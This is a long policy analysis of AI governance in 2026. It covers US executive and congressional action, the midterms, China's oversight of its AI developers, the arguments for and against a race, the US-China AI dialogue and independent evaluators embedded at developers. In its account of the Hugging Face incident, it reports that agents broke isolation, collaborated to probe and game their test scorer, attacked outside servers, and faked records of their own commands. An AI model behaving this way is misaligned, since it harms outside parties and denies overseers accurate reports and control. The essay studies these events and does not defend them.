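After an incident, a government may take steps it had already planned. Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities on June 2, and the White House launched it in mid-July, around the time of the Hugging Face attack. The launch date alone could make it look like a response to the attack.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI developers raises the same doubt about whether incidents prompt governments to act. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, connects rising pressure from federal agencies with the summer's autonomous breaches. But Axios reported in September that the investigation had been under way since before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The attack may have made the investigation more urgent, but can't have started it. The Commerce Department's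 chip rule came on November 16, 18 days after the Nvidia scandal broke. Agencies rarely write technical rules that quickly, so work on the rule may have begun before the scandal.

Some government responses have too many possible causes to attribute to any one event. Before the September accord, there had been the Hugging Face attack, further escapes by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's public call for more oversight and an election campaign in which AI was unpopular. The accord came 70 days after July 21 and less than three weeks after the mid-September call for oversight, but these intervals don't show which event mattered.

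An official's stated reason is better evidence of why a government acted. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, it cited national security concerns about possible jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A reported flaw, followed by a quick order and an official explanation that mentions the flaw, is fairly strong evidence that the flaw prompted the order. The explanation could still be incomplete, since the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months.

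A frightening incident is not always enough to make a government act. By December 4, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the US had no binding federal safety rule for frontier models. The government also hadn't strengthened the Commerce Department's testing center, formerly CAISI, which would have been an easy place to start. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

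### Whether proposals were ready

Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI measures before Congress in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, published in mid-September. Legislatures in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 by July, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Most of these bills did not concern frontier research, though, and the large number of bills did not mean that any one of them could win a majority.

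The proposals got much more serious after the election. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three frontier AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
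- The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside developers and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

SAFE is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. Most of its requirements would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, developers wouldn't face them until September 2028. The Commerce Department, however, could order emergency halts almost immediately.

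The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in November 2026 that House Republicans hoped to pass a lighter bill of their own before the new Congress met on January 3. The bill would give the testing center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. A deadline like this can encourage opponents of strict rules to legislate too, because they expect a worse bill later.

### What voters wanted

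In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that an earlier Pew Research Center survey had found 58% of American adults concerned that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. The two figures measure different things in different groups, so they don't show whether support for regulation rose.

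Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Many commentators relied heavily on this poll when they described the election as a mandate on AI. But the question combined two subjects, so it would count a voter who was angry about electricity prices near a data center, even if she had never thought about rogue models. Voters could also name several major factors. Shortly before the vote, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that polls still didn't put AI high among the issues that decided people's votes.

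Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of them were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules. The institute dislikes AI regulation, but its point about the variety is fair, since voters can reject a nearby data center because of noise and still welcome AI models that run elsewhere.

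Public anger about AI may lead Congress to act on electricity costs long before it requires safety tests. A 2024 study by Schiff, summarized by Signé, found that public attention on social media influenced lawmakers' attention to AI's economic effects but not to its ethics. The Senate's vote in November fits that pattern. Senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, while no frontier safety bill had comparable support.

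### What the election changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. From January, Democrats can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and choose which bills get a vote without the president's agreement.

Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

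Committee politics could also slow Congress down. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them. States may move faster. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments, so supporters of regulation can turn to the states if Congress stalls.

### Campaign money

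Two rival groups spent heavily on the 2026 election. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. Its political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

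| Group | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races, against 59% for Public First, according to NDTV Profit, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The Los Angeles Times also reported that its ads were designed to discuss subjects such as immigration and might not mention AI at all, so its victories are weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

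Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a June primary for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result. The campaign against him may still have frightened other legislators, which was partly its purpose.

By the fall, openly supporting the industry had become risky. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups largely stayed out of general elections. Industry money probably helped delay legislation while few voters were paying attention, but it didn't prevent the election of a Congress more interested in regulation.

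### Appeals and investigations

Warnings from inside the industry helped make AI a recognized problem. Executives asked for more government oversight in the fall, and many employees had come to doubt that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Executives who ask for limits on their own business are more believable than competitors who ask for the same limits. But the appeals had produced no federal law by early December.

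The industry also took conflicting positions. OpenAI had asked for mandatory testing in June, while its president helped to fund a group that opposed strict regulation, so legislators on either side could find support there. Signé describes research that calls big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can define the problem, supply the solution and fund the political campaign for it. OpenAI and people connected with it did all three in 2026.

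Investigations can force companies to disclose information they don't provide voluntarily. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel documents and testimony from executives about possible unfair or deceptive practices. Companies would have to comply, but the commission would be enforcing existing consumer law and couldn't use the investigation to license models. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to get rules that keep out competitors.

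In early December, the House and Senate questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Senate Banking Committee planned to question the commerce secretary on December 17. These hearings concerned chips and espionage, but Democrats and outside groups also wanted to examine how AI developers disclose safety incidents. Hearings could document specific failures, which are easier to write laws about than vague fears.

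### The economy and the president

Trump sees AI as an engine of the American stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. That gives him a reason to avoid rules that might frighten investors. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and Trump then pressed the board to reinstate him. The timing suggests an economic motive but doesn't prove one, because Trump and Huang were also close.

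The economy's dependence on AI investment could also increase state involvement. If AI companies' shares collapsed, the US government might rescue some of them and demand control in return, as it did with financial companies in 2008. House progressives introduced a resolution in October opposing such bailouts. Economic dependence seems to discourage regulation during a boom, but its effect in a crash is unknown.

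The president's hostility to regulation is a clearer obstacle. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports his arguments that a slowdown could help Chinese companies and that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress while he remained opposed. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut."

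Yet Trump's administration was willing to control particular models. In July it began dictating which companies could use new ones, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the administration approved releases. Sam Altman said he didn't mind safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A president can oppose general rules partly because they would limit his freedom to act case by case.

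### Forecasts of stronger control

Forecasts of greater state involvement differ. Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project, which might involve contracts without public ownership, while Cheng and Katzke expect smaller controls to accumulate. A licensing law would support Cheng and Katzke's forecast but wouldn't settle whether Aschenbrenner's is right. Crowell & Moring predicts, more modestly, that Democrats will probably press for frontier safety legislation, though its scope and timing are uncertain under divided government.

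A useful forecast of mandatory licensing would specify a federal law, in force by a certain date, that forbids developers to release a covered model without approval. The MONITOR Act would meet that definition, but the June testing order would not, nor would a request that a company felt unable to refuse. A forecast of nationalization would need to exclude passive stakes, like the 5% stake OpenAI proposed.

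Evidence from 2026 suggests that a licensing law is unlikely in 2027 unless Trump changes his mind or a new incident leads many Republicans to support one. Nationalization seems even less likely, because no comparable bill has serious support and officials can get much of the control they want without it. These are judgments, and one severe attack could prove them wrong.

### Which conditions seem necessary

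Judging from a handful of cases in one country, the executive branch seems to act quickly only when officials see a specific problem, have a legal power they think they can use, and face no objection from the president strong enough to stop them. All three conditions were present when the government acted against Anthropic in February and June, and apparently when it tightened chip controls in November.

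A lasting law seems to require a recognized problem, a bill that a majority can accept, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2026, there was no agreement on a bill, and neither the president's signature nor enough votes to override a veto.

Public concern, a favorable election, warnings from executives and a dramatic incident all seem helpful but not necessary for executive action, since the Pentagon punished Anthropic without any of them. They may matter much more for a law, because legislators need a reason to spend time on AI and anger the industry. If Congress passed a strong frontier AI law in a year without a dramatic incident, that would show that such incidents are not necessary for legislation either. If another serious attack killed people and Congress still did nothing, the veto and party divisions would look like much bigger obstacles than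 a lack of public attention.

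## How rivalry with China affects state control

American officials cite competition with China as a reason both to control AI developers and to leave them alone. Supporters of a government-led project often assume that Beijing can direct its companies as it likes. Opponents of regulation warn that caution will let China overtake the United States. Knowing how the Chinese state treats its own developers helps in judging both arguments.

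### How the Chinese state takes part

China's leading AI developers, like those in the United States, are mostly private companies. The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering." Officials influence developers through registration, data rules, cybersecurity reviews, government purchases, partnerships with state-owned companies and informal guidance, so they have little need to seize the companies or their assets.

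The best-documented powers cover services for the public. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and registration for any such service that could influence public opinion. The measures forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, among many other things, and allow officials to make a company explain its training data. Registration has become routine. Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, reported three newly registered services in Shanghai in June 2026, two in Beijing in July and two more in Shanghai in September.

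The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer that used an unreleased model only for its own research would not have to register it, so the Chinese rules have much the same gap as an American testing scheme tied to release.

Public money and computing power could affect research more directly. The Cairo Review reports that the agency supervising the central government's companies has pushed them to invest more in computing and to support open-source AI. China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, provides for government purchases of computing services, evaluation of models, and national monitoring and allocation of computing power. In January 2025, the state also set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). A developer that rents chips from a state company presumably has good reason to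 follow official advice, but this is inferred from the arrangement, not from a documented order.

Beijing also blocked Meta from acquiring an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP story in The Standard from May 2026. The evidence on travel is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, but its sources were anonymous and the instruction was not a published rule.

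It is much harder to find out how often party officials change a developer's research plans. They clearly have the means, but also reasons to be careful. Chinese developers depend on engineers who could leave, on commercial customers and on freedom to experiment. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and Chinese policy documents strongly emphasize attracting talent. The Cairo Review concludes that Beijing is further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, although its everyday influence is greater than Washington's.

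Beijing might tighten its control over AI developers if an indispensable one resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious safety or political incident, or if a crisis began over Taiwan. It might also do so if developers used foreign data centers to escape its oversight, or if an American company crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, the Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions, and would seize a company only if those failed.

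### What outsiders don't know about military work

The Cairo Review has found no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry. The known ties are closer in the United States, where it reports that Anthropic engineers work inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations against China.

That is useful evidence against the claim that Chinese developers are simply branches of the army, but it can't rule out secret work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His remark doesn't cover who supplies the military's AI. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the military could use those models without asking permission.

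Outsiders don't know whether China's military or security services are training their own frontier model, how much computing power they could devote to one, or what private developers have agreed to do in a war. Anyone confident about one of these points is relying on a general view of the Chinese government.

### How rivalry pushes Washington in both directions

Theft is the most direct reason for more state control. In the spring of 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Such accusations strengthen the case for the security clearances and secrecy rules of a government-led project.

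Rivalry with China also affects state control through the military use of AI. News reports in June described the NSA using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. An agency that relies on a model for this work will want to be sure that the developer can't withdraw it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He wasn't asking for a government-led project, but people who see the lead as a defense could easily conclude that the government should supply chips and electricity to protect it, and then help decide what developers do with them.

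The same wish to stay ahead also makes officials reluctant to regulate. In September, President Trump said he was unwilling to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, as quoted by VOA. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, had similarly warned of the risk of not being first.

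Heavy-handed control could also help Chinese developers find customers. A hospital in Brazil that lost access to Fable 5 in June, for example, might prefer a slightly weaker Chinese model that it could download and keep. The Cairo Review predicts that such episodes will make Chinese open models more attractive abroad, which would defeat part of the purpose of American controls.

In practice, these arguments mostly affect different decisions. A limit on training runs would slow American developers, while an export license slows Chinese ones, and in 2026 the administration preferred export licenses. Its November 16 rule on chips in foreign data centers requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. So far, rivalry has strengthened control over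 who gets American technology and weakened the case for controlling the pace of research. A Chinese breakthrough could change this, because officials who feared the United States was behind might see merging its developers as the fastest way to catch up.

Some Chinese government advisers reason similarly. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published new calls for caution on November 30, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, responded that development matters most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. The Chinese experts also supported working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay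 zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the Hong Kong forum where they spoke.

Each government may also misread the other. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override military needs, and American analysts often treat Beijing's influence over developers as de facto nationalization. If both governments act on these readings, each country's security measures become a reason for the other to adopt stronger ones.

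### The argument that a race defeats itself

Corin Katzke, who also co-wrote the forecast of soft nationalization, thinks that the usual case for a race supports cooperation instead. The argument by Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments act rationally and care most about survival.
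3. A government that saw its rival about to succeed would therefore have a strong reason to stop it, if necessary by force.
4. A system able to defeat a foreign army could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that.
5. Whoever controlled such a system might no longer need the consent of voters, legislators or courts, so even the winner could lose its democracy.
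6. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, provided it can trust the other to hold back.

People commonly use the first two premises to justify a race. Katzke and Futerman add the dangers that follow from them, and conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

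As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the rival races at 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 1 + 4*p* on average, which is always more than 4*p*, so racing is the better choice however much the government trusts its rival to hold back.

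The main objection is that leaders may assign a value of 5 to winning alone. They may think that their own scientists can control the system, or that they can finish before anyone reacts. A leader who believes either can accept that superintelligence would be decisive and still want to race.

Katzke and Futerman can reply that such a leader has to explain why a nuclear-armed rival would wait to be defeated rather than attack. The leader could argue that the advantage would be too small to provoke an attack, but then there would be much less reason to spend trillions of dollars on a crash program. This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could decide a war, but a weaker one to officials who want better weapons, stronger cyber defenses and a larger share of the market, because their case never depended on a decisive advantage. Most of what Trump and Bessent said in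 2026 concerned these more ordinary aims.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, which supports Katzke and Futerman's third premise. The two governments would still need to trust each other, and that depends on how well each can check what the other is doing.

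### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, describe a version of the threat-of-sabotage scenario, in which countries restrain each other without much trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning has five main steps:

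1. A country close to superintelligence endangers its rivals in either case. If it keeps control of the system, it may dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is at risk.
2. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it finish.
3. They have the means, because a frontier project needs large data centers, a lot of electricity and many staff, all of which are open to spying and attack.
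4. Each government knows this, so it expects an attempt at dominance to provoke sabotage.
5. Governments will therefore avoid such attempts, even without a treaty.

A rival might begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or breaking into the data center's network, and would bomb the building only as a last resort. Barnett and Scher point to American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work. These cases make the second and third steps plausible. They are poor evidence for the fifth, because Iran and North Korea were much weaker than their attackers and Germany was already at war. None of the three cases involved two equally powerful countries at peace deterring each other by threatening sabotage.

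*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a serious objection to deterrence that relies on sabotage. Developers and governments will keep improving their defenses, and AI may help them find intruders. If quiet sabotage stops working, the only remaining threat is a missile strike. Deterrence would then require a president to risk war over a training run whose purpose might be unclear, and the rival might not believe the president would take that risk.

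Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that governments can maintain the balance by making clear in advance which steps would follow which provocations, keeping data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting each other see enough to avoid panic. They also deny recommending attacks, and compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence, which described a dangerous situation so that governments could manage it.

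The reply explains how to make sabotage less likely to cause a war, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about better defenses. Each government would still have to leave its most valuable project vulnerable to sabotage by its main rival, which is very hard to do while protecting the model weights. A president who deliberately allowed this would also have trouble explaining it to Congress.

Neither analysis supports a race, but acting on either would require more state involvement than the United States had in 2026. If Washington promised to hold back, it would need the legal power to stop OpenAI, Google and every other developer. If Beijing threatened to disable an American training run, the White House would be very unlikely to leave the response to the developer's chief executive. In either case, the government would need to know about large training runs and be able to halt them.

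### The AI dialogue and incident channel

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but almost no further cooperation had followed. Bessent said in May that one aim of the dialogue was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors," such as criminals and terrorists.

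The first session took place during trade talks in the United States from September 20 to 23. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Officials later added their own interpretations.

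| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Officials' wider aim | Reduce shared risks and misunderstandings while still competing | A step toward global governance, with a central role for the United Nations |

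The difference in names matters little, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence." The disagreement about the United Nations is more serious. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman asking for the UN to have the central role. Trump, however, told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation."

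The channel is meant for warnings about serious incidents, but the governments haven't published enough detail to show how useful it is. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, it is unclear whether Washington would have to alert Beijing, how soon, or how much it would have to reveal. A warning could prevent Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack only if Beijing believed it.

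Bessent hoped to go further. In September he mentioned protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons. On November 10 he added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, in a Caixin column on November 24, also wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw another benefit in safety talks, which could give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This gives Washington a reason to keep talking, but it may make Chinese participants less open.

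Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA pointed out that none of the written statements from the meeting mention this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side therefore has a shared text it could later cite.

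Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it involves senior leaders but is also exposed to trade disputes. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule the week of the summit. The Cairo Review predicted over the summer that the talks would be more useful for managing crises than for limiting AI development, and nothing the governments have published since suggests otherwise.

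It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on November 21 that the two sides had confirmed a session for November 27. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen doesn't seem to have counted as this exchange, because five days later Caixin still described the next round as due in November. No public confirmation that the November 27 session was held or postponed had emerged by early December.

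## Arrangements among developers that work without states

The main argument for designing checks on AI research as though governments were absent is that a developer can give an outside examiner a desk and a laptop without waiting for Congress to pass a law or for the United States and China to reach an agreement. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and two outside research groups published the results of an investigation four weeks after agreeing on it, whereas the yearly audits that Illinois will require don't begin until 2028.

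The other argument is that a government inspector works for the same state as soldiers and spies. If she finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, other officials may want to use it, as the NSA reportedly did with Mythos. A nonprofit evaluator has no such use for the model, and it can't blacklist a developer that refuses a military contract.

Developers can check each other to some extent. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, according to OpenAI's account at the time. But a company won't readily show a competitor its unreleased models or its training methods, so later arrangements have relied on third parties.

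### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually frank about what they could and couldn't see. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had shared a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked.

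The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The company gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

They could also partly check whether OpenAI had given them everything. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this and other checks, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The method depends on having a complete copy of the board, which OpenAI also supplied.

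They couldn't check other things at all. They had no direct access to the company's systems and couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Their agreement covered seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. It left out how the behavior had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got and whether the planned fixes would help. METR thinks a full investigation should trace an incident to its causes in training and test the proposed remedies, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

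The evidence was partly unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the record of their own commands. The examples that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also couldn't read all the material in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

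OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The published findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which suggests it didn't use this power to protect its reputation. But the report is much better evidence of what the agents did in one week of July than of whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

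### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei took the attack as a warning to every developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed slowing capability growth enough for safety research to keep up, without halting training. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

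He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

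Only the first step can work without states, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, was winning. Embedding evaluators in a company partly addresses this objection, provided that the company doesn't decide what they see and publish.

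### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, published by NDTV. Anthropic became more flexible, and in mid-October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to its internal tools. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table compares four of the arrangements.

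| Evaluator | Size or length | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its own findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review under way | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
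| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; facts learned from staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. If Anthropic removes a passage, METR can say publicly that it disagrees, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage contained. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. But a bank examiner works for the government and can use its legal powers if the bank doesn't cooperate.

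Anthropic also says that evaluators need financial and operational independence from the company they examine. That is hard to reconcile with its choice of Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such ties.

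METR uses its own funding, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's record is some reassurance about its independence. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that a section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic redacted much of the November report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators.

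OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the four assessing organizations can read the company's internal chat, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei gave to evaluators. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the program a retreat from Altman's pledge.

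OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also linked the program to its promises under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The investigations are still useful. METR, for example, can search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehavior that the company's own monitors missed. But OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, and nobody could make it offer more.

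### Why one developer rarely slows alone

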